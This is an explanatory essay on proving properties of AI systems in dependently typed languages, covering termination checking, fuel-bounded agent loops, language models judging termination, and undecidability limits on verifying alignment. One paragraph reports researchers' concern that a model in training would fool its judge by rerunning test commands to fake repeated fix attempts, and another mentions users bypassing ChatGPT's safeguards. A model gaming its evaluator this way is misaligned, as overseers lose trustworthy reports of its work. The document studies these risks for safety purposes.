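# Provable guarantees for AI systems in dependently typed languages: what can be verified and what cannot

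## Types as statements and programs as proofs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program, or a machine it controls, has a stated property. One way to do this is to write the program, the property and its proof in a dependently typed language, whose compiler checks all three before the program runs. *Propositions as Types* (Wadler, 2015) lists examples of what people have built this way, including a C compiler with a proof of correctness, a computer-checked proof of the four-colour theorem, and twenty thousand lines of browser plug-ins.

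Some researchers want the same kind of assurance for AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that experiments alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system, and that above some level of risk, developers should have to provide a quantitative guarantee, ideally a proof. A proof in one of these languages can guarantee only what a type can state.

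### Types that mention values

A type specifies what kind of thing a value is. The number 7 has the type Nat, for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A function that counts the letters in a word has the type String → Nat, because it takes text and returns a natural number. During type checking, the compiler goes through the source code to confirm that every function gets the kind of input it accepts and that every program has the type its author declared. In an ordinary typed language, this catches errors such as taking the square root of a name but misses many others. *Great expectations* (2025), a paper on doing statistics in a dependently typed language, notes that simple types cannot express constraints such as a probability lying between 0 and 1 or a sample size being positive. If a probability's type is only "decimal number", the compiler will accept a value of 7.

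A dependent type is a type that mentions a value. The documentation of Agda, one of the languages in question, uses the type Vec n, for vectors of length n, and Mat n m, for matrices of n rows and m columns. Matrix multiplication then has the type

```
Mat i j → Mat j k → Mat i k
```

and the repeated j forces the columns of the first matrix to match the rows of the second. A program that multiplies a 3 × 4 matrix by a 5 × 2 matrix does not compile. As Baston (2024), in *Agent-Based Logics in Dependent Type Theory*, points out, the running program then needs no size check of its own. The value of an input can also settle the type of the output. The function that builds an identity matrix has the type (n : ℕ) → Mat n n, so for the input 3 its result has type Mat 3 3, and for 8 it has type Mat 8 8.

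### Propositions as types

A dependently typed language becomes a logic when we read its types as propositions. A type specifies what counts as a value of that type, and a proposition, in these languages, specifies what counts as evidence for it. If a proposition is a type, then a proof is a value of that type, and writing a proof is writing a program.

| Statement | Type | What a proof consists of |
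|---|---|---|
| A and B | pair type | a proof of A and a proof of B |
| A or B | tagged choice | a proof of one side, with a tag for which side |
| if A then B | function type A → B | a program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B |
| not A | function from A to the empty type | a program that would turn a proof of A into a value of a type that has none |
| for every x, P(x) | dependent function type (x : A) → P x | a program that returns a proof of P(x) for whatever x it receives |
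| there exists an x with P(x) | dependent pair type | one particular x, and a proof of P(x) |

The program that takes a pair and returns its first half is a proof of "if A and B, then A". The logician Haskell Curry noticed the match between function types and implications in 1934. William Howard extended it to "and" and "or" in a manuscript circulated in 1969 and published in 1980, and he proposed what are now called dependent types to cover "for every" and "there exists". He also made explicit that simplifying a proof corresponds to running a program, which Wadler calls the deepest level of the match. Type checking and proof checking are therefore the same operation, which is how *Mechanising Denotational Semantics in Agda* (2026) describes Agda's checker.

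The type (n : ℕ) → PrimeFactor n, an example from Agda's documentation, can be read in two ways. A value of PrimeFactor n is a number together with a proof that it is prime and divides n. To a programmer, this is the type of a function that never returns a wrong factor. To a logician, it is the statement that every natural number has a prime factor, which is how the documentation explains it. The statement fails for 1, which has no prime factor, so no function has this type. Such a function can be written if n is restricted to 2 and above.

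This reading imposes two conditions. First, a proof that something exists must contain an example of it. Showing that the absence of a factor leads to a contradiction therefore does not prove that a factor exists, unless the user adds the relevant law of classical logic as an assumption. Second, every program must either finish or keep responding, because an endless loop could be given any type, including the empty type, and would then "prove" every statement.

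### A tank of capacity 10

Take a water tank that holds 10 units. In the language Lean, a function that adds water can require a proof that the water will fit:

```lean
def add (level inflow : Nat) (ok : level + inflow ≤ 10) :
    { n : Nat // n ≤ 10 } :=
  ⟨level + inflow, ok⟩
```

The first two arguments are ordinary numbers. The third, `ok`, has the statement `level + inflow ≤ 10` as its type, so the caller must pass a proof of it. The result type on the second line means "a number n together with a proof that n is at most 10", a pair of the "there exists" kind. The last line builds the pair from the sum and the caller's proof. The pattern comes from the Lean textbook *Functional Programming in Lean*, where a function that returns the third entry of a list also takes a proof that the list has more than two entries.

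```lean
#eval add 6 3 (by decide)   -- prints 9
#eval add 6 5 (by decide)   -- does not compile
```

`by decide` runs a small procedure that checks whether a concrete statement is true and, if it is, builds the proof. It succeeds for 6 + 3 ≤ 10. For 6 + 5 ≤ 10, the compiler reports that `decide` has proved the proposition false and produces no program.

A real controller does not know the water level at the time of compiling. It gets a reading from a sensor while it runs, so it has to test the sum then:

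```lean
def fill (reading inflow : Nat) : Option { n : Nat // n ≤ 10 } :=
  if ok : reading + inflow ≤ 10 then some (add reading inflow ok)
  else none
```

Inside the `then` branch, `ok` is the evidence that the test succeeded, and the call to `add` uses it. The test still happens at run time, but if the programmer deletes the test, the call no longer compiles.

Now suppose that the sensor reads 4 when the tank holds 8. An inflow of 5 passes the test, since 4 + 5 is 9. The function returns 9 with a proof attached, and the tank overflows by 3 units, even though every line of the code is correct. The type doesn't connect the number `reading` to the water in the tank, and no type could. The Lean textbook distinguishes mathematical propositions from facts about the world, such as whether penguins fly, which it places outside the scope of a theorem prover.

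The proof can account for a bounded sensor error. If the true level never exceeds the reading by more than 1, the program can include the true level as another quantity in the proof, with `level ≤ reading + 1` as a hypothesis, and test for `reading + inflow ≤ 9`. The theorem then applies to the level in the tank, provided the hypothesis holds. The proof does not establish that the sensor is this accurate, so someone has to check that separately.

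A second gap arises because a proof covers only what the type states, and the programmer may write a type that doesn't fully describe the intended behavior. A version of `add` that ignores both numbers and always returns 0 has the same type, because 0 is at most 10. To rule it out, the result type would also have to include `n = level + inflow`.

### Five languages

Work on AI systems mainly uses five languages, which differ more in emphasis than in principle. One difference is whether users write proofs directly as programs or use tactics, commands that build a proof step by step.

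- Agda comes from Chalmers in Sweden; its users write proofs directly as programs, since, as *When Agda met Vampire* (2026) notes, it has no separate tactic language.
- Idris is a close relative that Baston considers better suited to practical programming than to proving mathematical theorems.
- Rocq, formerly Coq, takes its new name from the Inria site at Rocquencourt, its first home; Rocq's *Introduction and Contents* describes users who generate proofs by entering a series of tactics.
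- Lean is a full programming language as well as a prover, and Lean's tutorial presents it as a single language for defining objects, stating theorems and writing their proofs.
- F* hands much of the proving to an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides many logical formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data; according to F*'s *A Capsule Summary of F*, its compiler produces OCaml, F#, C or Wasm.

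F* also relies heavily on refinement types, which are ordinary types plus a logical condition. The example on F*'s home page is a function that joins two lists, and its result type requires the length of the output to equal the sum of the input lengths. When the compiler generates OCaml code, it removes the condition and its proof and leaves an ordinary list function, so the guarantee adds no run-time overhead.

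### Other ways of checking

Testing, model checking and run-time monitoring also give grounds for trusting a program, but different ones from type checking.

Testing runs a program on chosen inputs, so it can find faults but leaves open what happens on other inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also suggest that a million miles of driving without an intervention shows a failure rate of probably less than one in a million miles. That "probably" is weaker than it sounds, since a car that fails on average once in a million miles still has about a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. They caution that other drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, in which case the earlier miles would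 no longer be evidence of the current failure rate.

In model checking, a tool explores every state that a mathematical model of the system can reach. If some state breaks the rule, the tool returns the steps that lead there. This is instant for a tank with eleven possible levels, but the number of states multiplies with each added component, and quantities such as speed vary continuously. Related tools for physical systems compute all the states a system might reach, and they have the same problems. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) report that when such tools analyse a neural network together with its surroundings, their guarantees usually hold only up to a fixed time horizon, and performance drops quickly as the horizon or the system grows.

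Run-time monitoring checks the real system as it operates and intervenes when a condition fails. The `if` in `fill` is a small monitor. It can use only the data the sensors deliver, and it needs a safe fallback for when the check fails. Type checking happens before the program runs and covers every input, but somebody has to find the proof.

### Safety, liveness and the parts of a guarantee

A safety property states that something bad never happens during a run, for example that the tank never holds more than 10 units. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, for example that an empty tank eventually fills to 8. A finite record of a run can show the moment a safety property was violated, but it can't refute a liveness property, because the tank might still fill later. A controller that never opens the valve never violates the safety property, but it also never fills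 the tank. The type of `add` concerns only safety. Writers on AI often use the word "safety" more broadly. Dalrymple and colleagues use it for the most important specifications of correct behaviour, whether these are safety or liveness properties.

Their analysis of a guarantee has three components. A world model is a mathematical description of the environment in which a system acts and of how its actions change it. A specification is a formal statement of what the system must do or must never do. A verifier supplies the assurance that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In a dependently typed language, this assurance is a proof that the type checker has checked. They observe that without a world model, one can verify only relations between a program's inputs and outputs, while people usually care about outcomes. For example, the tank function's type describes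 the number it returns but does not cover the flood.

Daggitt and colleagues give an example with all three, a car on a straight road in a crosswind, taken from earlier work by Boyer and others. The world model is a few lines of Agda. At each step the wind speed changes by some shift, the car's position changes by its velocity plus the wind, and the sensor returns the position plus some error. The specification is that if the wind never shifts by more than 1 per unit of time and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25, the car never leaves the road. The proof is by induction over the sequence of shifts and errors, so it holds for a drive of any length, whereas the automatic tools would have to stop at some horizon. The sensor error is an explicit hypothesis of the theorem, unlike in the first version of the tank. The theorem does not cover a gust that shifts the wind by 2, or anything that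 happens between steps, since the model treats time as discrete, a simplification that Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge.

Properties of an AI system that concern water levels or road positions are good candidates for this form, because these are numbers and someone has already written down the physics. "Never gives harmful advice" is a much worse candidate. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether advice is harmful can depend on many kinds of facts about the world, and that people dispute the edge cases of harm.

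Other systems fall between these, and their behaviour can be formalised only in part. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), Wang, Friedland and colleagues trained language models for programming and other computer tasks, with rewards tied to formal conditions on each stage of the work. Lean or Python code checks the conditions that a program can decide, and another language model judges those that require interpretation. They worried that the model in training would learn to fool this judge, for instance by rerunning the same test command to give the appearance of repeated attempts at a fix. They therefore added penalties for such tricks, which ordinary code can detect.

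## Proving that a program ends or keeps responding

A program that never finishes can do harm in a proof language even if nobody runs it. David Turner, who designed the functional language Miranda, shows why with a single line in *Total Functional Programming* (2004):

```
loop n = 1 + loop n
```

In a functional language, a definition is also an equation that users can calculate with. Setting n to 0 in the definition of loop gives loop 0 = 1 + loop 0. Subtracting loop 0 from both sides leaves 0 = 1, from which every other statement follows, including that a tank never overflows. The subtraction is invalid because it assumes that loop 0 is a number, but the computation never produces one.

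One option is to give up algebraic laws such as e − e = 0. Turner (1995), in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, points out that Haskell programmers already can't assume this law, because evaluating e might go on forever. He proposed keeping such laws by banning programs that don't terminate, so that every expression in the language yields a result. Such a total language cannot express every computation. Dependently typed languages have the same limitation, at least for the programs they use as proofs.

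*Termination Checking in Agda-Core* (Jacques, 2026) has an even shorter example, a "proof" of 0 = 1 that consists of a call to itself. A missing case can also allow a false proof. Idris' *Theorem Proving* defines a function that returns the first item of a list but has no case for the empty list, then applies it to an empty list to get a value of the empty type. A total function therefore has to cover every input as well as finish.

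Vazou, Seidel and Jhala (2014), in *From Safety To Termination And Back*, ran into the problem outside proof languages while building LiquidHaskell, which checks refinement types in Haskell programs with an SMT solver. One of their test functions takes a number n of at least 0, and its type requires a result that is at least 0 and less than n. For positive n it returns n − 1. For 0 it calls itself on 0 forever, so it never returns a result that violates the type. If a program calls it on 0, the result would have to be both at least 0 and less than 0. No such number exists, so the checker treats the code after the call as unreachable and accepts a division by zero there. But Haskell computes a value only when it is needed. The program never needs the result of the call, so it skips the endless computation and crashes on the division. The researchers therefore had to prove termination as well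 before they could trust their safety proofs.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Each language therefore accepts only programs it can recognise as halting, and rejects some that do halt. When Idris rejects a definition for this reason, it reports the function as "possibly not terminating".

### Recursions that must end

Functional programs repeat work by recursion, that is, by functions that call themselves. Turner's 1995 rule is that a function may call itself only on a part of its own input. This is structural recursion. Agda's natural numbers are either `zero` or `suc n`, the successor of a smaller number n, and addition follows that shape:

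```
plus zero    m = m
plus (suc n) m = suc (plus n m)
```

Each call removes one `suc`, so `plus 3 4` makes three further calls and stops. Turner also had to restrict data types. If a type contains functions that take that type as input, a program can run forever without any recursive function. *System FR as Foundations for Stainless* (Hamza, Voirol and Kunčak, 2019) gives a three-line example in Scala.

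The compiler can check structural recursion by looking at the program's text, so the check is quick but depends on how a function is written. Lean's *Recursive Definitions* gives a countdown function that passes the check when it takes n apart by pattern matching but fails when it uses a Boolean test for zero and a subtraction. Turner estimated that about 80% of the algorithms people ordinarily write already have the structural form, and that programmers could recast many of the rest without making them slower. For example, they could replace quicksort with a version of treesort that makes the same comparisons. Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor was hard to recast, though, and after three years of further work Turner (2000), in a final report also titled *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, called such rewritings non-obvious and rather unnatural.

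Euclid's algorithm replaces the pair (a, b) by (b, a mod b), where a mod b is the remainder of a divided by b, until the second number is 0. From 18 and 48 the pairs are:

(18, 48) → (48, 18) → (18, 12) → (12, 6) → (6, 0)

The answer is 6. The remainder is not a part of either number in the structural sense, and the first number even rises from 18 to 48. The second number, however, falls every time: 48, 18, 12, 6, 0. In well-founded recursion the programmer names such a quantity, the measure, and proves that it falls at each call:

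```lean
def euclid (a b : Nat) : Nat :=
  if h : b = 0 then a else euclid b (a % b)
termination_by b
decreasing_by exact Nat.mod_lt a (Nat.pos_of_ne_zero h)
```

The third line names b as the measure. The last line proves that a mod b is less than b, using the fact `h` that b is not 0 in this branch. The measure must also belong to a well-founded order, which means its values can't keep decreasing forever. Natural numbers qualify, but positive fractions don't. For example, if a robot halves its distance to the wall at each step, that distance always decreases but the robot never reaches the wall.

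Sometimes no single number falls. The standard example is the Ackermann function:

```
ack 0       n       = n + 1
ack (m + 1) 0       = ack m 1
ack (m + 1) (n + 1) = ack m (ack (m + 1) n)
```

To compute `ack 2 3`, the program first computes `ack 2 2`, which is 7, and then calls `ack 1 7`. The second argument rises from 3 to 7, but the arguments still decrease in lexicographic order, the order of words in a dictionary. This order compares the second arguments only when the first are equal, so both (2, 2) and (1, 7) come before (2, 3). The first argument can decrease only finitely many times, and while it stays the same the second must decrease, so the recursion ends.

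Agda also accepts functions for which no such order works:

```
swap zero    n = n
swap (suc m) n = swap n m
```

`swap 3 5` calls `swap 5 2`, which calls `swap 2 4`, then `swap 4 1`, and so on. Both arguments rise and fall, but after every two calls each is one smaller. A checker can detect this using the size-change principle, which Jacques explains in detail. For each call, the checker records whether each new argument is smaller than, equal to or not comparable with each old one. It then combines the records along every cycle of calls and accepts the program if each cycle that could repeat forever makes some argument smaller. Lean's automatic search tries only single arguments, certain differences and tuples of these, so here the user has to supply a measure. The sum m + n works because it drops by one at each call.

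### Switching the check off

All three languages let a programmer override the termination checker, but some overrides put much more at risk than others. The table is based on Lean, Idris and Agda's *Termination Checking*.

| Language | Override | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agda | `TERMINATING` | Agda skips the check and treats the function as terminating, so a false proof can pass; the `--safe` mode forbids it |
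| Agda | `NON_TERMINATING` | the function runs normally, but the type checker never computes with it |
| Idris | `assert_smaller`, `assert_total` | the checker takes the programmer's word |
| Lean | `partial` | the proof checker treats the function as a black box, and the result type must have at least one value |
| Lean | `unsafe` | no restrictions, but every definition that uses the function must also carry the mark |

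Of these, Lean's `partial` poses the least risk to the logic. A `partial` function can't have a false statement as its result type, because that type must have at least one value and a false statement is a type with none. Idris is the most permissive. It accepts functions that may not terminate unless the author asks for `total`, and its manual says of the totality checker, "Do not rely on it for your proofs yet!"

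Even without an override, a Lean termination proof is about the definition in the logic, and the compiler produces the running program from a slightly different version. According to Lean's documentation, users can add rewriting rules, tagged `wf_preprocess`, that hide a recursive call from the logic, so Lean may accept a function that runs forever once compiled. Few users will write such a rule, but anyone who relies on a termination theorem should search the code for one.

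### Programs that should not end

A tank controller or a household robot should run for years, and a proof that it terminates would be a proof of a defect. Turner raised this objection himself, by asking how anyone could write an operating system in a language where every program ends. The answer was to separate data, which is finite, from codata, which may be infinite. An operating system is then a function from a stream of requests to a stream of responses. In Turner's notation, where `<>` puts one item in front of a stream, a tank controller could be:

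```
control (reading <> later) = valve reading <> control later
```

This function calls itself forever, but it produces a valve command before each new call. The right property for it is productivity, which *Productive Coprogramming with Guarded Recursion*, by Atkey and McBride, defines as the guarantee that each piece of an infinite output arrives in finite time. Like termination, productivity is undecidable, so compilers again use a checkable rule instead. Turner's rule requires the function to put an item at the front of the result before it calls itself, and the Idris manual describes nearly the same test.

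The rule rejects some productive programs. Turner's example is the stream of even numbers, defined as 2 followed by the same stream with 2 added to each item. The rule rejects this definition because the addition comes between the first item and the recursive call.

Sized types can handle such cases by putting a number into the type. Hamza and colleagues write Stream[X](n) for a stream from which a program can take n items without getting stuck. The tail of such a stream must supply n − 1 items. A function can build a stream that repeats x forever by calling itself for n − 1 items and putting x in front of the result. Because n falls at each call, the definition passes the type check for every n. If the function instead put x in front of the tail of that result, the check would fail, because that tail supplies only n − 2 items, one fewer than the type requires. This version does hang when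 a program asks for its second item. The definition of the even numbers passes, because adding 2 to every item uses up no items.

Hamza and colleagues proved their system sound in Rocq and used it on about 14,000 lines of Scala. Only the checker uses the number n, so the compiled program doesn't contain it. Agda also has sized types, but Jacques notes known issues in current implementations, so they are a doubtful basis for a guarantee for now.

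The controller that never opens the valve is also productive, and the type of `control` above places no condition on the responses that would rule it out.

### How long "eventually" can be

Proving that a program terminates or is productive does not guarantee that it will finish or produce its next output within a given time. Lean, Agda and LiquidHaskell all correctly accept the Ackermann function as terminating, but `ack 4 2` is 2^65536 − 3, a number with 19,729 digits, and the definition above can reach it only by adding 1 at a time. A machine doing a billion additions per second since the Big Bang would have done fewer than 10^27.

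Turner conceded in 2000 that for many purposes a program must not only end but do so within feasible time and memory. He pointed to Martin Hofmann's work on a type system in which every program runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Even this guarantee is too loose for a robot's brakes, because it limits the number of steps but not the time each one takes, which depends on the hardware.

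### A step budget for an agent

Many current AI agents are loops around a language model: the program sends the model a history, the model replies with a command or a final answer, and the program runs the command and adds the output to the history. No measure falls here. The history grows, and nothing obliges the model ever to finish. Turner's 1995 paper has a device for such cases, which it calls a sledge-hammer: give the function an extra number and count it down at each call. Programmers call this number fuel. In Lean:

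```lean
inductive Reply where
  | act    (command : String)
  | finish (answer : String)

def runAgent (model : String → IO Reply) (tool : String → IO String) :
    Nat → String → IO (Option String)
  | 0, _ => pure none
  | budget + 1, history => do
    match ← model history with
    | .finish answer => pure (some answer)
    | .act command =>
      let output ← tool command
      runAgent model tool budget (history ++ output)
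```

`IO` marks an action that deals with the outside world, such as a network request. The function is structurally recursive on the budget, so Lean accepts it without a separate termination proof. The model is an argument of the function, so the result holds for any model, including one whose outputs would otherwise keep the loop going.

Lean has checked that the recursion ends for every budget. A short induction on the budget then shows that, with a budget of n, the loop makes at most n calls to the model and at most n calls to the tool. It also shows that if every call finishes, the loop stops with an answer, with `none`, or with an error that one of the calls raised. The type of `runAgent` doesn't mention the number of calls, so Lean will check that bound only if someone states and proves it as a separate theorem.

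The proof that the loop stops depends on every call returning. A function that waits forever on a dead server also has the type `String → IO Reply`, and Lean will accept it under `partial`. A real system therefore needs a time limit on each call, which the operating system or the network library must enforce. Two agents that wait for each other's messages can both pass the check and still hang. The proof also does not establish whether the answer is right, whether n steps are enough for the task, or what the commands do, and even the first command might delete the user's files. If a command starts a background process, that process can keep running after the loop stops.

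Idris' library module *Data.Fuel* defines fuel as either dry or containing more fuel, and `limit n` provides n units. The module also defines `forever`, an endless supply, and labels it "fundamentally partial". A console program on Hackage, the archive of Haskell packages, shows a typical use. Its total interpreter takes fuel and an interactive program, and returns nothing if the fuel runs out. A developer who wants the program to run without limit passes `forever`, so the lack of a guarantee is visible where the developer chose the fuel.

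### Language models as judges of termination

The checkers described so far need a program in the right form or a measure from the programmer. Other tools try to decide whether ordinary code terminates, and *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can compete with them. It uses the termination category of the 2025 International Competition on Software Verification, which contains 2,328 C programs, 65.6% of which terminate on all inputs. The model had to decide whether each program always terminates. If it answered no, it also had to supply a witness, a graph of program states with a cycle that describes an infinite run. A separate verification tool then checked the witness.

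The competition's scoring punishes mistakes heavily, above all the mistake of calling an endless program safe:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| correctly "terminates" | +2 |
| correctly "does not terminate", valid witness | +1 |
| correctly "does not terminate", invalid witness | 0 |
| "unknown" | 0 |
| wrongly "does not terminate" | −16 |
| wrongly "terminates" | −32 |

Sultan and colleagues collected 20 answers per program from each model. In the main setting, they drew 10 of the 20 and counted a verdict only if all 10 agreed; otherwise they recorded "unknown". GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, behind only PROTON, the tool that won the competition. The open-weight models CWM and Qwen3-32B scored 3,129 and 2,895, below the runner-up, UAutomizer. GPT-4o, which does no extended reasoning before it answers, scored 546.

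Much of this depends on taking a vote among several answers. With single answers, Qwen3-32B's score fell to 225 and GPT-4o's to −5,145, because a few confident errors cancel the points from hundreds of correct verdicts. GPT-5's score changed least, and its remaining errors were mostly on programs with several threads. All the models did worse on longer programs.

The comparison is slightly uneven. The models were not official entrants, and they ran on different hardware with many attempts per program, while the classical tools had 15 minutes of processor time. But Sultan and colleagues used one witness checker where the competition uses several, which probably lowered the models' scores. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the limits of current ones.

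The models were much worse at producing witnesses than verdicts. When GPT-5 correctly judged that a program could run forever, only 41.4% of its witnesses passed the check, compared with 40.7% for Claude. Most of the failures were well-formed graphs that described an impossible run. An easier format helped somewhat. On 40 short programs, the models had to write a formula for the inputs that cause an endless run, such as "x is negative and y is zero", and a solver compared it with a human annotator's formula. Claude was right on the first attempt 87% of the time, compared with 80% with graphs. It scored 77% on a harder set with products and squares.

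The competition required no evidence for a correct "terminates", so two thirds of the programs tested only the models' judgement. A proof language can't rely on such a verdict, because one wrong "terminates" can let in a proof of 0 = 1. But a model can safely suggest a measure, such as b for Euclid's algorithm or m + n for `swap`, because Lean checks that the measure decreases at every call and gives a compile error if it doesn't.

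## What a terminating language cannot express or prove

Every termination checker rejects some programs that do halt. Sometimes the programmer can write the same function in another way that the checker accepts, as Turner did when he replaced quicksort with treesort, but for some functions no accepted version exists.

### A function missing from every total language

McBride (2003), in *on termination*, a message to a mailing list for Haskell programmers, gives a short version of the argument. Take any total language and look at its programs from natural numbers to natural numbers. A program's source text is a string of characters, and a string of characters is also one very large number, the program's code. Now define two functions:

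```
eval code x = the result of program number `code` on input x,
              or 0 if `code` is not the code of an accepted program
evil code   = 1 + eval code code
```

The compiler can check whether a code belongs to an accepted program, and all accepted programs finish, so `eval` always finishes. So does `evil`, because `evil n` is just 1 + `eval n n`. Suppose `evil` can be written in the language, and let `c` be its code. Then `evil c` equals 1 + `eval c c`, which is 1 + `evil c`. No number is one more than itself, so `evil` cannot be written in the language. Neither can `eval`, because `evil` would be easy to write using it. Logicians call this a diagonal argument: in a table with a row for each program and a column for each input, `evil` differs from every row at the entry on the diagonal.

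The argument requires a compiler that can always decide whether to accept a program. The set of all programs that halt on every input covers every total function, but no compiler can decide which programs belong to it. Veldhuizen states in *Tradeoffs in Metaprogramming* that no language with a decidable set of programs expresses exactly the total functions. Extending the language doesn't remove this limit. McBride points out that one can always build a larger total language that includes `eval` for the smaller one, but the larger language then lacks an `eval` for itself.

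*Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (Coquand, 2026) shows how close a language can get to interpreting itself. Coquand had the language model Claude write Agda proofs about Basic Recursive Arithmetic, a small formal system whose functions use only simple counting recursion. An evaluator for this system would grow like the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any function in the system. Claude instead built a machine that runs a coded program for a given number of steps. With a hint from Coquand about the method, it also constructed, for each function f, another function in the system that takes an input and calculates a sufficient number of steps for running f on it. No single function in the system can do this for every f, because combining it with the step machine would give an evaluator.

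### Short programs with long proofs

Some functions also need much longer programs in a total language than in a general-purpose one. Manuel Blum proved this in 1967, and Robert Harper's blog post *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014) explains the theorem. For any total language and any computable blow-up f, such as f(n) = 2^(2^n), there is a function that the total language can express only with programs longer than f(n), where n is the length of the function's shortest program in a general-purpose language.

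A variation on `evil` shows why. Fix a number n, and for each input x let d(x) be 1 more than the largest result that any program of at most 2^(2^n) characters in the total language gives on x. In a general-purpose language, the program for d consists of an interpreter for the total language, a loop and the number n. Only n varies, and it takes up only as many characters as it has digits, so for large n the whole program is shorter than n characters. In the total language, no program of up to 2^(2^n) characters computes d, because d(x) is larger than the result of every such program on x. A longer program computes d by including all of those programs and returning 1 more than their largest result on x.

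Harper explains that a program in a total language must contain the proof of its own termination, while in a general-purpose language the proof stays outside the program. He illustrates this with Gödel's System T, a small total language whose only loop counts down by one. A System T program can compute the greatest common divisor, but it is slow because somewhere in the code a timer must count down by ones. Lean avoids the slowdown because the proof that b decreases in `euclid` is separate from the code that runs. Harper describes the same separation in NuPRL, an older proof assistant. The theorem still applies to the program and proof together, since the compiler checks both, so the extra length moves into the proof.

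The theorem guarantees only that a bad case exists, as Harper concedes, and nobody needs the function d. He also mentions the Collatz procedure, which halves even numbers, replaces an odd number m by 3m + 1 and stops at 1. It takes a few lines of code, but by 2014 mathematicians had been trying for decades to prove that it always stops. One of Coquand's proofs depends on the saving in length. It uses a program that searches through all proofs in the system for a statement of a certain form. This program must be very short, and it can be, because it does not have to include the reason why the search ends.

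### Recursion as a request

Advocates of total languages often concede that guaranteed termination costs them the ability to express every computation. McBride, in *Turing-Completeness Totally Free*, calls this a false confession. His reply is that a total language can describe any recursion as long as the type does not promise an answer. One of his examples is a roundabout function that returns its input unchanged:

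```
fusc zero    = zero
fusc (suc n) = suc (fusc (fusc n))
```

Agda rejects it, because the outer call works on the result of the inner one and nothing in the text shows that this result is smaller than `suc n`. McBride replaces each recursive call with a request. In simplified notation:

```
fusc zero    = return zero
fusc (suc n) = do
  a ← call n
  b ← call a
  return (suc b)
```

Here `call n` runs nothing. It produces a piece of data that records a request for the value at n, along with how to continue for each possible reply. The new `fusc` doesn't call itself, so Agda accepts it. Functional programmers handle printing and network access in a similar way, as effects that the program requests and something else carries out. McBride treats recursion as one more effect, and the programmer can choose later how to carry it out:

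| How the calls run | Result type | What the type promises |
|---|---|---|
| with a fixed amount of fuel | Maybe T | an answer or "no answer yet" |
| step by step | Delay T | at each step, an answer or an offer to continue |
| on inputs with a termination proof | T | an answer |

For the last option, McBride uses a method by Ana Bove and Venanzio Capretta. It uses the function's definition to derive a predicate on inputs, called the domain, which holds when the chain of calls from that input ends. For `fusc`, the domain contains zero, and it contains `suc n` if it contains both n and the result of `fusc n`. A proof by induction that `fusc n` equals n shows that every number is in the domain. This turns the description into an ordinary total function, and the compiler can drop the proof and run the original two lines. A programmer can write the function first and prove termination later, or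 never. Types can guarantee safety even without termination. A program of type `Delay { n // n ≤ 10 }` may never produce a water level, but any level it does produce is at most 10.

This does not defeat the diagonal argument. McBride accepts that a total language can state some termination claims that it cannot prove, including one about its own evaluator. A programmer can describe `eval` as a set of requests and run it with fuel, but the language cannot prove that the domain of `eval` contains every program.

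### What Rice's theorem rules out

The programs discussed so far were written in a total language by choice, whereas Rice's theorem (1953) is about arbitrary programs in a general-purpose language. A property of behaviour depends only on which inputs a program halts on and what it returns for them, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of behaviour for every program. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) notes that the theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having at most 100 states.

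For any program M and input x, there is a controller that runs M on x and then opens the tank's valve for good. The tank overflows if and only if M halts on x. An algorithm that could decide for every controller whether it ever floods the tank would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

Veldhuizen distinguishes two degrees of difficulty. If the property is that every output of a program is safe, and an algorithm can test any single output, a search through all inputs and running times will eventually find a violation if there is one. If there is none, the search runs forever and never confirms the property. If the program must also halt on every input, the problem becomes strictly harder, and in general no search can confirm or refute the combined property.

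### An argument for machines that halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) use Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, meaning that it implements its intended objective. They argue that developers should therefore build systems from components with proven properties and ensure that these systems always halt.

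Melo and colleagues start from a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. The judge approves some output for every input and rejects some output for at least one input. Alignment is then a non-trivial property of behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies. A judge for a water level is one line of code, but for harmful advice, writing the judge is most of the problem, for the reasons that Dalrymple and colleagues give. Melo and colleagues recognise this difficulty, known as outer alignment, and deliberately set it aside.

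They also treat an AI system as an arbitrary program. Their informal proof assumes a verifier that can judge any system and constructs an adversary that contains the verifier, runs it on the adversary's own code and does the opposite of what it predicts. The formal version reduces the question to the halting problem but assumes that a program that never answers lacks the property. If the judge examines only outputs, such a program violates nothing, so the reduction has to run the other way, as with the tank controller above, but the conclusion still holds.

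A real computer has finite memory, so an exhaustive check could in principle settle any question about it. Melo and colleagues answer that checking one computer takes a much larger one, which needs a still larger one to check it. Their argument is about computing resources, which Rice's theorem doesn't address. The adversary also has to be big enough to contain the verifier, so the argument doesn't rule out a verifier that works on every system much smaller than itself.

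Melo and colleagues propose starting with neural networks that process each input in a fixed number of operations and therefore always halt. If the input has a fixed length of L bits, one can run the network on all 2^L inputs and apply the judge to each result. Alignment is then decidable, though they call the check intractable. A 40-character prompt at 8 bits per character has about 2 × 10^96 possible values.

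A less demanding option is a filter that runs the judge on each output and substitutes a pre-approved one if the judge rejects it. The `fill` function works this way when it returns `none`. Melo and colleagues offer the filter for any model that is sure to halt. Veldhuizen describes the same filter for arbitrary programs, because a program that never produces an output produces nothing unsafe. The filter can therefore block unsafe outputs even if the program might not halt. Halting ensures that there will be an output, which matters when the lack of one is dangerous, for example if the valve is already open.

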